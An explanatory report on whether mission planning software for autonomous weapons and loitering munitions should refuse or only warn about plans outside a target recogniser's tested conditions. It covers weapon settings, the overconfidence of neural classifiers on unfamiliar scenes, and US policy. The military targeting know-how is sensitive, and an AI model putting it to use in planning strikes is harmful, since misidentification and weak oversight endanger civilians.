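# Mission planning software as an enforcer of validated operating conditions for autonomous weapons

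## Autonomous weapons, mission planning and tested conditions

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before launch, military staff use mission planning software to set what the weapon will look for, where it will search and for how long. In flight, the weapon depends on a target recogniser, which is onboard software, often a trained neural network, that labels objects in the sensor data as targets or non-targets. Testers have tried the recogniser on certain vehicles, over certain ground, and in certain light and weather. A planner can easily send the weapon into other conditions and may not notice. Because the plan already exists as data, the planning software could compare it with the test records before launch. If the plan goes beyond the tested conditions, the software could block it, or warn the planner and let them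 continue.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above comes from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. It may change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross, applies nearly the same test as the directive but includes mines, which the directive excludes from its scope. Neither definition requires the weapon to use artificial intelligence.

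The mission plan can determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Under the American definition, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. The same aircraft could therefore count as semi-autonomous when staff send it after one formation, and as autonomous when they send it after any tank of that model within a defined area.

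*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for a wider definition, under which software that picks targets and directs munitions is itself an autonomous weapon. Planning software in the sense used here does not meet that definition, because staff choose the targets and the program records their choice. It would meet the definition if it began assigning targets without them.

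Much of the discussion concerns loitering munitions, expendable armed drones that fly over an area until they find a target or their time runs out. Many of them are not autonomous weapons in ordinary use. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 models and found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as needing a person to authorise each strike. Their long search time sets them apart. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons built to destroy air-defence sites: a homing missile with about four and a half minutes of flight and a range of about 55 miles, and a loitering munition that can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. The light hardly changes during the missile's flight, but it can go from full sun to darkness during the longer search.

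The target-class library is the stored set of object types or signatures that the recogniser can look for, and the planner picks from it. A signature might be a shape, a heat pattern or a radar emission. Bode and Watts note that it only approximates the thing the planner has in mind. The mission file is the data that the planning software produces and the crew loads into the weapon. The validated conditions are the combinations of target, terrain, light, weather and viewing angle in which tests showed acceptable performance. Because each combination has to be tested, good results in the desert at dusk and in snow at noon do not show that the weapon will perform acceptably in snow at dusk.

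### From the order to the end of the flight

Suppose a commander orders the destruction of enemy armoured vehicles moving through a valley before they reach a bridge. In the mission planning software, a planner selects armoured vehicles from the target-class library, draws a search area around the valley, plots a route to it and allows two hours of searching. The planner also sets what the munition does if it finds nothing. The software writes the mission file, the crew loads it, and someone with the authority to do so orders the launch.

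The munition flies its route with the recogniser inactive. The recogniser switches on at the edge of the search area, and from then on the weapon needs no human input. It searches the valley and compares the sensor data with the selected classes. If it finds a match, it tracks the object, dives and explodes. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, explains that military writers call this a "detect-to-engage" sequence or a kill chain. If two hours pass without a match, the munition ends its mission, for example by disarming and crashing in a spot that the planner chose.

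How late a person can still intervene depends mostly on whether the munition keeps a data link. With a link, an operator may be able to move the search area or call off a strike in its last moments. Jamming or distance can cut the link, and according to the Brookings commentary, autonomous weapons are most useful in places without communications. Details vary by weapon, but in this generic mission the last chances to intervene are as follows.

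| Setting | Who fixes it | Last chance to change it without a link | Last chance with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the target-class library | Developers, before delivery | Last software update before loading | The same |
| Classes to attack | Planner | Launch, by loading a new file | During the search, if the weapon accepts new settings |
| Route and search area | Planner | Launch, by loading a new file | In flight, if the weapon accepts new settings |
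| Length of search and self-termination | Planner, within the design's limits | Launch, by loading a new file | In flight, if the weapon accepts new settings |
| Attack on a particular object | Recogniser | None after launch | Shortly before impact, by waving off |
| Light, weather and ground cover | Nobody | Launch, by waiting or cancelling | In flight, by recalling the munition or moving the search |

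The bottom row causes much of the trouble. The planner chooses a place, a start time and a duration, and these determine the light, which has no separate entry in the plan. Suppose a search is planned for 14:00 to 16:00, with sunset at 16:30, but a truck breaks down and delays the launch by ninety minutes. The search now runs until 17:30, with its last hour after sunset, although nobody has changed the target, the area or the length of the search.

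### Why the recogniser still returns a label

Because of how it calculates its output, an ordinary trained classifier in unfamiliar surroundings still assigns a class, without delay or any indication that it cannot identify the object.

A neural network learns to classify images from labelled examples. For each new image, it computes a score for every class it was trained on, and a final step, the softmax, converts the scores into shares. The share of class *i* is e^(s_i) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all the classes, where *s* is the score. The shares add up to one for any image, even if it shows something outside those classes, such as a snowdrift, so one class nearly always has the largest share. The size of that share depends only on how far the class's score exceeds the others. Engineers read it as the network's confidence, but the formula does not measure whether the image resembles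 anything in the training set.

A simple example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A recogniser sorts objects into two classes, armoured vehicle and other, using only how many degrees warmer an object is than the ground around it. Testers run it in desert daylight, when armoured vehicles are 15 to 20 degrees warmer than the hot sand and ordinary lorries are at most 5 degrees warmer. The recogniser has learned to divide the classes at 10 degrees, so it makes no errors in these tests. The score for "armoured vehicle" minus the score for "other", *g*, rises by one for every 2 degrees above that line and falls by one for every 2 degrees below it. With two classes, the softmax gives the confidence in "armoured vehicle" as 1/(1 + e^(−g)). An armoured vehicle at 20 degrees has a *g* of 5 and a confidence of 99.3%, while a lorry at 5 degrees has a *g* of −2.5 and a confidence of only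 7.6%.

A planner then sends the weapon to find the same armoured vehicles in snow at dusk. The ground is far colder than in the tests, and a lorry with its engine running is 40 degrees warmer than the ground. The gap between the recogniser's scores is 15, so it labels the lorry an armoured vehicle with over 99.9999% confidence, higher than for any armoured vehicle in the tests.

A real network uses thousands of features instead of a single temperature, but its last step is often the same, and a feature that separated the classes well in the tests can cause errors elsewhere. Setting a minimum confidence for attack stops only low-confidence errors, so it does not help with the lorry. Adding a third class for "none of these" does not fully solve the problem either, since the network has to learn that class from examples too.

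The sensor, the recogniser and the flight software can each fail. The Brookings commentary distinguishes between a camera that falters in unusual weather, an algorithm that mislabels the picture, and a program that misjudges the distance to the target. Bode and Watts list weather, enemy decoys and background clutter among the factors that degrade automatic recognition, and warn that systems built on machine learning may be "brittle", working reliably only where the surroundings match the training data.

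Nobody has measured the recogniser's performance outside the validated conditions, so nobody knows whether it will fail in the snow, and the confidence figure cannot replace a test. Dark hulls might be easier to pick out against snow than dusty ones against sand. The developers may even have trained the network on winter pictures but never run a winter test.

### Lawful, intended and tested

A colleague who asks the planner whether the snow mission is all right might be asking whether it is lawful, whether it is what the commander wants, or whether the weapon has been shown to work in such conditions. People easily confuse these questions, whose answers come from different sources.

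International humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, determines whether the plan is lawful. It requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, not to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and to take precautions. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when. The ICRC therefore holds that commanders must judge, at activation, every strike the weapon could make across the whole search area for as long as it is active. It also holds that people must make this judgement, because whether something is a military objective depends on context in ways that no formula fully captures. Software can help by showing them useful facts, such as the location of a hospital.

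If the situation changes after a commander gives an order, it may be unclear whether the plan still matches the commander's intent. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has broken up to seek cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Even a flawless recogniser would not resolve this question, because the answer depends on what the commander approved.

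A narrower question is whether the plan falls within tested conditions, meaning that the weapon has been tested with acceptable results against these vehicles, on this kind of ground, and in this light and weather. This is the only one of the three questions that a comparison with test records can answer, so it is the natural one to give to software. The Department of Defense also treats it separately. Commanders must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their testing, and a separate paragraph requires them to follow the law of war.

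A plan can pass any of these tests and fail another. A mission against armoured vehicles in desert daylight may be within the validated conditions, but if there is a crowded market in the search area, the strike may be unlawful even if the recogniser finds the right vehicle every time. The test records contain nothing about who is near the vehicle. If the planner makes the search area too wide, the munition may destroy a lawful target in the next valley that the commander wanted left alone. In the snow mission, the valley may be empty of civilians and the commander may want exactly those vehicles destroyed, but no one has tested the recogniser in snow at dusk.

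The questions are related because the ICRC says the law requires a commander to foresee what a weapon might strike. A commander who doesn't know how the recogniser behaves in snow will struggle to do that, so a missing test weakens the legal case for the mission. How much it weakens the case depends on what else is in the valley. A poor recogniser may only waste a munition if there is nothing but enemy armour for miles, but it may lead to the deaths of drivers if there is a road full of lorries nearby.

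### Refuse or warn

The planning software has found that the snow mission lies outside the validated conditions. Should it respond with a hard refusal, which produces no usable mission file, or an advisory warning, which reports the breach and lets the planner continue?

Mission planning software can refuse a mission that falls outside the weapon's tested conditions, or it can only warn the planner. The argument for refusal is that a tired planner with a deadline can click past a warning, and without a data link, nobody can prevent a wrong strike after launch. The weapon's own confidence also does not reliably show in flight that something is wrong.

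However, the software has established only that a test is missing. If the recogniser would have coped with the snow, this is a false refusal, and the armoured vehicles reach the bridge. Staff may also choose another weapon, perhaps artillery, that does more damage to the surroundings. The Department of Defense's definition of minimising failures excludes seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The software's check also depends on accurate test records. If the records overstate what was tested, the software will accept a plan that falls outside the validated conditions, a missed breach, without warning the planner.

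## What is set before launch in existing weapons

A plan check can use only the data in the planning software. For existing weapons, that data usually includes a search area. The weapon may already store the target types, and the search often ends after a set distance or when the fuel runs out, rather than after a set time.

Most public information about these settings comes from the weapons' makers, or from journalists and researchers who rely on them. Watts and Bode (2023) compiled the catalogue behind their study of loitering munitions from brochures, press releases, defence ministries' factsheets, news reports and earlier catalogues. Makers use such material to advertise range and accuracy, and seldom explain what a planner has to enter.

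### Radar-seeking loitering munitions

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), finds air-defence radars by their transmissions. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with IAI's help, describes how the weapon works. The crew programs the Harpy on the ground and launches it from a canister, normally on a lorry. It flies to a predefined loitering area, circles there and compares the signals it receives with a stored database of known air-defence systems. When a signal matches, the Harpy dives on the source. If the radar goes silent, it breaks off the attack and, according to Bode and Watts, goes back to circling.

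Bode and Watts add that the crew enters the loitering area as a programmed route or as GPS coordinates, and that the Harpy searches for radars in frequency bands set in advance. It is unclear whether staff choose radar types for each mission or load the whole database every time. If they choose types, planning software could look up the test results for each one. If they load the whole database, a single untested entry would put every mission outside the validated conditions. Radar types, their operating modes and other transmitters nearby would matter more to those conditions than daylight, which does not affect a radar's transmissions.

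Public figures for the Harpy's search time differ. Bode and Watts, citing IAI, give an endurance of nine hours, while the Brookings commentary gives a search time of two and a half hours. IAI has upgraded the weapon several times, so the figures may describe different versions. Both figures are maximums, and it is unclear whether a planner can set a shorter search.

It is also unclear what the Harpy does if it finds no target. Weapons Parade, a hobby site, reports that it destroys itself when its fuel runs out. That is plausible, because The Aviationist notes that IAI did not design the Harpy for recovery, but IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) does not mention self-destruction. *HARPY* does call the weapon "fully autonomous", and IAI adds on its product page that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. Bode and Watts could not verify when armed forces use it that way. IAI added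 a data link in the early 2000s so that an operator could designate targets remotely.

The Harop shares the Harpy's airframe but carries a daylight and infrared camera in place of the radar seeker. Staff program it to fly to a holding area. An operator then steers it over a data link with a range of about 200 km, picks a target on the video, starts the attack and can still abort it. In this mode, the Harop needs no target-class library because a person recognises the target. IAI is less clear about who identifies targets. In its brochure *HAROP* (2025), it says the munition seeks, locates and identifies them over nine hours, but also promises human control of the attack. Brookings puts the endurance at up to six hours.

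IAI's smaller Mini Harpy has both kinds of seeker. According to The Aviationist, it can attack radars autonomously but needs an operator for strikes with the camera. IAI, however, claims in *MINI HARPY* (2025) that the weapon has one hour of endurance and offers "automatic search and engagement" of moving and stationary targets of all types, even in adverse weather. Software could not use that claim as a limit because IAI does not specify the weather, and fog, heavy rain and falling snow affect an infrared camera to different degrees.

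### Missiles that search for vehicles or ships

The public record is much better for Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by a squadron leader, lists its settings: the target's position and altitude, where the search starts and stops, the self-destruct distance and the attack mode. Mulholland marked manual entry of these values as a future feature, which suggests that in 2006 they came from data that staff had prepared before take-off. The missile flies to the start point, and its radar then sweeps the ground ahead. If it has found nothing by the stop point, it flies on to the set distance and destroys itself.

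The attack mode determines how the missiles use the target position. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same ground. In a column attack, three or six missiles each target a different vehicle in the line. In an area attack, up to twelve missiles each calculate a separate search area from the target position, the weapon's number and the order of release. A plan check would therefore have to reproduce the missiles' calculation, because checking only the entered position would miss much of the ground they search. The US Air Force later tried preset rules for cooperating bombs in its Golden Horde trials.

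Mulholland's list does not include time of day, but this matters less for Brimstone than for a loitering munition. Brimstone flies faster than sound, and CSIS gives the original version a range of 8 to 20 km. Even at the speed of sound, 20 km takes about a minute, so the light hardly changes between launch and the end of the search. According to Army Technology, staff can also use the search start point to reduce collateral damage, because the missile does not search until it has passed that point.

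The list contains no target type either. The missile classifies what its radar detects, and Mulholland described it as effective against tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles. It is unclear whether a planner could limit it to tanks. The maker, MBDA (2025), lists three modes for the current missile: following a laser spot, following a laser spot while also using its radar, and fire-and-forget. The conditions in which the recogniser was tested matter most in fire-and-forget mode.

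During trials in 2005, the Royal Air Force fired 22 missiles and scored 21 hits, using every attack mode against stationary and moving targets. With three modes and two kinds of target, that averages fewer than four shots per combination, even before separating them by terrain or weather. Mulholland called the missile usable in all weather, day and night, but listed urban environments and targets at sea as future work for the seeker's algorithms. The air force thus knew that the recogniser was not ready for some surroundings. The settings he listed had no entry for surroundings, so they would not have distinguished coordinates in a town from any others.

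CSIS reports that crews fired 11 missiles in the Brimstone 2 trials, some at the edge of the weapon's performance. The only miss was a shot from very short range, which left the missile too little time to acquire its target. Planning software could catch that error using only the distance to the target.

Anti-ship missiles have to search for their targets because ships move. Even at the speed of sound, a missile takes nearly 15 minutes to fly 300 km, and a ship travelling at 30 knots covers almost 14 km in that time. The American LRASM (Long Range Anti-Ship Missile) flies to an initial point, where its sensors start to locate and identify the target, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In a 2013 test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the missile followed a planned route, switched to autonomous guidance about halfway and hit an unmanned 260-foot ship.

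Lockheed Martin, which makes LRASM, claims that rough position data are enough for the missile to find its "pre-defined target". *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), calls the guidance semi-autonomous. Both descriptions suggest that staff choose a particular ship or group of ships, but neither explains how they enter the choice. DOT&E reports that the missile carries a library of threat targets, which the Navy is improving for a version called C-3. It is unclear how staff define the search area, whether they can set a time limit on the search, and what the missile does if nothing matches.

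The testing of LRASM shows how little an envelope file might contain when a weapon enters service. The first version reached Air Force bombers in December 2018 and Navy fighters in November 2019. DOT&E noted in that period that the flight tests had not taken place in realistic operational environments, and that the Navy had not finished accrediting the simulation it needed to assess the missile. According to DOT&E, the Navy then fielded the next version, LRASM 1.1, in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. The Navy had already done integrated flight tests, so some test data existed, but planning software that refused every untested condition might have ruled out much of what the Navy bought the missile for.

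Norway's Naval Strike Missile identifies the class of a ship, according to its maker, Kongsberg (2022). A class is narrower than "warship" but wider than one vessel, and two navies may own ships of the same class. Kongsberg also lists demonstrations against targets close to the shoreline, one with the missile approaching over land and one from the sea. These would fit naturally in an envelope file if Kongsberg published the light, weather and number of shots. In a 2014 briefing, Kongsberg placed target recognition for land attack on its development roadmap. *Precision Strike against Sea & Land* (2026) now markets the missile for use at sea and on land, at ranges beyond 300 km. It is unclear how planners enter the ship class and search area, and what happens if the missile finds no match.

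### Drones with learned recognisers

A few years ago, loitering munitions rarely used recognisers that learn from example pictures, or at least makers rarely mentioned them. In 2023 Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 models they studied: the Lancet-3, which Russia has used in Ukraine, and the Turkish Kargu-2. A reference to AI does not show that the weapon attacks without approval. The Kargu-2's maker, STM, spoke of tests with machine vision and of swarms of up to 20 aircraft.

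The evidence on settings for drones in Ukraine is poor. Bode and Watts describe flight modes for the Polish Warmate, which Ukrainian forces have used. The drone can follow a route the operator specifies, circle a designated area, fly in the direction of its camera or make a slow dive while the operator selects a target. These settings control where the drone flies, while a person chooses the target. An official at the American maker AeroVironment said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission with its Switchblade drone "pretty much exists today". Bode and Watts also relayed suggestions that the war could push makers to change their software accordingly. This evidence dates from the first half of 2023 or earlier, so it doesn't show what drones in Ukraine do now, or how their crews enter target classes and time limits.

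Newer products combine planning and target recognition. With AEVEX's *CompassEngage*, the operator defines a target and generates a mission data package containing terrain, imagery and "environmental context". The drone then searches the area, identifies the target with an AI recogniser and steers into it by camera, even without GPS. AEVEX says this takes minimal operator input, but does not explain how the operator bounds the area, whether the search has a time limit, or what the drone does if it finds nothing. The environmental context is the most interesting item for a plan check, because it might include the season or ground cover.

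The American company Teledyne FLIR OEM sells its recogniser, Prism SKR, to firms that build their own drones and missiles. Defense Advancement reports that an upgrade added mission scripts, terrain-aware operation, and a plugin for QGroundControl, a common program for planning drone flights. Developers can write the scripts with the help of a language model. The firm that builds the weapon chooses the daylight camera, which complicates any envelope file because test results from one camera may not hold for another with a different lens or resolution. Teledyne therefore could not assume that its own test results apply to every weapon that uses the software. The search limits, and what the weapon does if it finds nothing, presumably depend on the builder too.

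Larger missiles are also gaining target recognition based on machine learning. In Autonomy Global's *AI-Enhanced Sea Breaker Missile Brings Autonomous Precision Strike to GNSS-Denied Seas*, the Israeli maker Rafael claims AI-based target recognition and "advanced mission planning" for Sea Breaker, which has a range of up to 300 km. The missile also has a data link that keeps a person involved. It is unclear from the phrase "advanced mission planning" what the software checks.

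### How planning became easier

Planners once had to do much more of the recogniser's work. In the early 1990s, the US Air Force was developing guided weapons that would find their targets using an imaging sensor, without an operator. In *Intelligence Support and Mission Planning for Autonomous Precision-Guided Weapons*, a RAND study for the Air Force, Hura and McLeod (1993) examined what these weapons would require of planning staff.

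The weapons would compare the sensor's picture with templates, which were models of the target and the objects around it. To build templates for each target, staff needed high-resolution photographs, accurate coordinates, and the target's length, width, height and orientation. They also needed the same measurements for enough neighbouring objects to make the scene unique, and any existing radar or infrared pictures. The standard target files did not hold all this, so somebody would often have to measure more objects while planning the mission. No course yet taught people to do this. Companies bidding for the weapons were reluctant to ask for more data because an extra requirement could lose them the contract.

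Hura and McLeod broke the probability of success into five factors:

P(success) = P(launch) × P(transition to flight) × P(arrival) × P(acquisition) × P(damage)

Arrival means reaching the place where the sensor switches on, and acquisition means finding the target in the sensor's image. Nobody had a method for calculating the probability of acquisition, and staff could not verify before the mission that the weapon would find the target with the template they had built.

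Suppose the other four factors multiply to 0.8, and the commander wants a 90% chance of at least one success. If the probability of acquisition is 0.9, each weapon succeeds 72% of the time, and two are enough. If it is 0.25, each succeeds 20% of the time, and the commander needs eleven. Even the figure of eleven assumes that the weapons fail independently, which is unlikely if they all carry the same bad template. A bad template could also endanger bystanders. Hura and McLeod warned that if a template fitted more than one object, the weapon could hit the wrong one very precisely.

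One remedy that Hura and McLeod proposed comes close to an envelope file. It was a database of every free flight and every captive-carry test, in which an aircraft carries the sensor over a target without releasing the weapon. Planners would use it to estimate the probability of acquisition for comparable targets against comparable backgrounds, by day or night, and in similar weather and seasons. Hura and McLeod mentioned snow cover, foliage, humidity and rainwater on the ground. They thought the developers could build the database with modest funding. They also suggested photographing the target area at the sensor's wavelength, modeling the acquisition process mathematically, and simulating the picture the sensor would produce, which they considered the hardest. It is unclear whether the Air Force ever built the database.

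They also considered having the weapon ignore the picture and fly to the target's GPS coordinates if the best match scored below a threshold or barely above the second best. That works for a building, but a tank may have moved by then.

Hura and McLeod's later study, *Producing Target Models at a Central Facility*, developed a way to assess whether specialists at one site could build the models. With learned recognisers, the developer does most of this work, long before the mission. This saves the planner hours, but it also removes a chance to notice problems such as snow, which a planner would have thought about when looking for photographs of a snowy valley for a template.

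The American LOCAAS programme (Low Cost Autonomous Attack System) aimed to spare staff from locating each target in advance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each small munition was to search 50 km² on its own after release from more than 100 km away, and a fighter was to carry 16 of them. The programme's goals also included a low rate of attacks on false targets and a planned price of $33,000 per munition, in 1998 dollars, for a purchase of 12,000.

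With such a weapon, the recogniser makes more errors the larger the area it searches. The 16 munitions on one fighter could search 800 km². If the recogniser picks out, on average, one false target per 1,000 km² (an invented figure) and the area contains no real targets, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%. If snow doubles the rate, the chance rises to 80%. Halving the search area would bring it back to 55%, so a planner who learned of the problem before launch could shrink the area instead of cancelling the attack.

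### What planning software already computes

Existing planning tools check whether the weapon can physically carry out the plan. BAE Systems' *Mission management and precision engagement* describes software that plans routes, coordinates arrival times, and accounts for wind, terrain and the performance of aircraft and sensors. The software also computes the launch acceptability region, the area from which a weapon can reach its target after release. This region depends on the weapon and on the launching aircraft's height, speed and direction.

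Similar arithmetic applies to a loitering munition. Suppose the valley with the armoured vehicles lies 90 km from the launch site, and the munition flies at 180 km/h with fuel for two hours and 45 minutes. The outward flight takes 30 minutes and the search two hours, which leaves 15 minutes in reserve. A headwind of 60 km/h stretches the outward flight to 45 minutes and uses up the whole reserve. Software that required ten minutes of spare fuel would reject this plan or shorten the search. To check terrain clearance, the software subtracts the ground height from the planned altitude at each point of the route and looks for places where the difference is too small.

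Hura and McLeod described this kind of route planning in 1993. Staff combined digital maps of ground height with data on enemy air defences, then drew a route with a low risk of loss or let a program find one. Hura and McLeod cautioned that the models of the defences might be inaccurate.

BAE Systems does not say whether its software blocks a launch from outside the acceptable region or only displays the region. Artillery software that checks fire missions is a closer precedent for software that blocks a launch.

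The product descriptions from AEVEX, BAE Systems and Teledyne, IAI's brochures and Mulholland's briefing do not mention checking the plan against the conditions in which the recogniser was tested. The "sensor performance" in BAE's description probably refers to properties such as range and field of view, though it might include these conditions. BAE promises that its customers can "engage any target, anywhere, under any condition", which is hard to reconcile with a list of conditions to avoid.

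Such a tool could exist without appearing in public sources, because brochures and short product pages leave out most of what software does, and armed forces usually restrict access to their planning manuals. The question remains open for LRASM and the Naval Strike Missile. The closest thing in public is the test database that Hura and McLeod proposed in 1993, but they did not describe software that would use it to reject a plan.

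As far as makers, armed forces and outside observers have described them, the settings are as follows.

| Weapon or product | Target types | Search area | Time window | If it finds nothing | Strength of the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Stored radar database and frequency bands; choice per mission unclear | Loitering area, by route or coordinates | Up to its endurance; shorter setting unclear | Self-destruction, according to one weak source | Fair on the search, poor on its end |
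| Harop | Operator chooses on video | Holding area, then steered by the operator | Up to six or nine hours, depending on the source | Operator can continue or move the search; end of flight unclear | Fair, mostly from the maker |
| Mini Harpy | Radar signals, or operator's choice on video; maker claims more | Loitering area | Up to one hour | Unclear | Accounts of its autonomy differ |
| Brimstone | Armoured vehicles; choice per mission unclear | Target position, start and stop points, attack mode | Set by distance | Self-destructs at a set distance | Good for 2006, thinner for current versions |
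| LRASM | Threat library and a predefined target | Initial point; boundaries unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Fair on testing, poor on settings |
| Naval Strike Missile | Ship classes; method of entry unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly the maker's claims |
| Lancet-3 and Kargu-2 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Poor, and from 2023 |
| CompassEngage | Operator defines a target | Mission data package; boundaries unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Maker's claims only |
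| Prism SKR | Trained recogniser; choice per mission unclear | Mission script; details unclear | Unclear | Unclear; probably up to the weapon's builder | Maker's claims only |

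## What military policy and treaty drafts ask for

American policy and the drafts that states have discussed in Geneva specify results, such as a weapon that stops when it cannot stay within its limits, and mostly leave the means to armed forces and developers. Neither requires planning software to refuse a plan. They still matter to anyone specifying a plan check, because they affect who is accountable for a mission outside the tested conditions and how much control over the software a manufacturer may keep.

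### The duty to stop or ask

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under paragraph 1.2.a, testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements as commanders and operators intend, within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If a weapon needs senior review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff verify before formal development that its design meets this requirement.

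The duty applies to what the weapon does after launch, so a plan check cannot fulfil it. A munition without a data link cannot contact an operator, so it can only stop. A plan check can make such stops less common. If it shows that the munition would have to stop halfway through its search, the crew can choose another time to launch.

Paragraph 1.2.a uses people's intentions as the standard for the weapon and involves test records only indirectly. In the delayed valley mission, the last hour of the search falls after sunset. If the commander approved two hours over the valley, the munition stays within the approved time and area, and the paragraph does not obviously require it to stop at sunset. It would have to stop if someone had written daylight into the mission as a constraint. The paragraph's reference to environmental constraints allows this, but someone has to supply the constraint,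 and the test records are the obvious place to find it.

The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, also call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. An envelope file would be one way to record them.

### Use consistent with testing

Paragraph 2.12.a comes closest to a rule against the snow mission. It requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and approval. Combatant commanders are the senior officers who run American forces in a region or for a function such as transport.

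The directive does not define "consistent". On a narrow reading, commanders may use a weapon only in combinations of conditions that testers have tried. The snow mission at dusk would then be off limits, and a hard refusal would apply the rule. On a broader reading, commanders must respect the test results but may reason from them. If the weapon tested well in the desert at dusk and in snow at noon, a commander could decide that snow at dusk is probably close enough.

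The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with practice, since DOT&E's finding that LRASM's flight tests were unrealistic did not keep the missile out of service. It is also hard to reconcile with the glossary, where minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never engaging. Software that refused every untested combination would come close to never engaging, at least for a new weapon with few tests. Software cannot apply the broader reading, however. It can find the nearest tests and show them to the commander, but somebody has to judge whether they are near enough, which favours an advisory warning.

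The glossary's definition of an unintended engagement helps to separate serious breaches from minor ones. It covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A recogniser that mistakes lorries for tanks causes unintended engagements, whereas missing tanks in fog wastes munitions. Whoever specifies the planning software could therefore defend having it refuse a plan when the weapon is likely to mistake lorries for tanks, but only warn when the weapon may find no target.

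Paragraph 2.12.c contains a firmer prohibition. Commanders must ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside the categories exempt from senior review without specific approval. The exempt categories include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and certain defensive weapons that work under an operator's supervision. A planner could easily go outside them by changing the target from a particular tank formation to a model of tank and drawing a wide search area. If the weapon lacked approval, planning software could refuse such a plan without checking any test results. The refusal might also help to show that the weapon has no autonomous mode.

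Fire-and-forget missiles raise a similar problem. They count as semi-autonomous if crews rely on procedures to maximise the chance that only targets an operator selected are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. Planning software can help because much of this is a geometry problem. In 15 minutes of missile flight, a ship moving at 30 knots can reach any point in a circle of about 600 km² around its last known position. If other ships are inside that circle, the software could warn that the seeker may find one of them first, but it would miss any ship that nobody had reported.

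### When new conditions need new approval

Paragraph 4.1.a of the directive requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, its intended missions, environments or targets, or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The review takes place before formal development and again before fielding.

The directive does not define "substantially" either. A single mission in snow probably would not trigger a review, because the directive's paragraph concerns variants and their intended environments. If the army retrained the recogniser for winter and made snow a standard setting, the case for a review would be much stronger.

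For the envelope file, this means recording the approved conditions as well as the tested ones. More trials can extend the tested conditions, but only senior officials can extend the approval. If they approved a munition for deserts and it later did well in a snow trial, a check based only on test results would accept a mission in snow, for which the munition has no approval.

Before fielding, officials must also verify that someone is monitoring the environment, the data and the way forces use the weapon for changes that could contribute to failures. Records from the plan check would help with this. For example, if planners keep asking to use the weapon in snow at dusk, testers know to test those conditions next.

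In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review requirements in Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c. The waiver does not cover the duty to stop or ask in paragraph 1.2.a, or the duty to use weapons consistently with their testing. The directive gives field commanders no procedure for setting aside that second duty, so a specifier who wants an override has to devise one.

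The directive therefore allows a hard refusal but does not require one. A warning would fit its interface rules equally well, which require displays that trained operators readily understand and clear feedback on the weapon's status.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The directive may change. NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical notice from an American privacy group, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September.

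No public update to the directive appears to have followed by early December. The Pentagon may have revised it privately, but the 2023 version is still the latest available to outside developers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for autonomous weapons should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and that officials want it to have acquisition powers. If Congress agrees, the same headquarters could both buy these weapons and be responsible for using them consistently with their testing.

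The memorandum's rules on suppliers already affect the design of a plan check. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of at most a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely see the rule on contracts as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic.

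A hard refusal prevents the use of a weapon, so it matters who controls the refusal. If the government sets the limits and can change them, it is restricting itself, which the memorandum allows. But a manufacturer that holds the only key for making an envelope file valid, or can narrow the limits by remote update, has the power that agencies must rule out.

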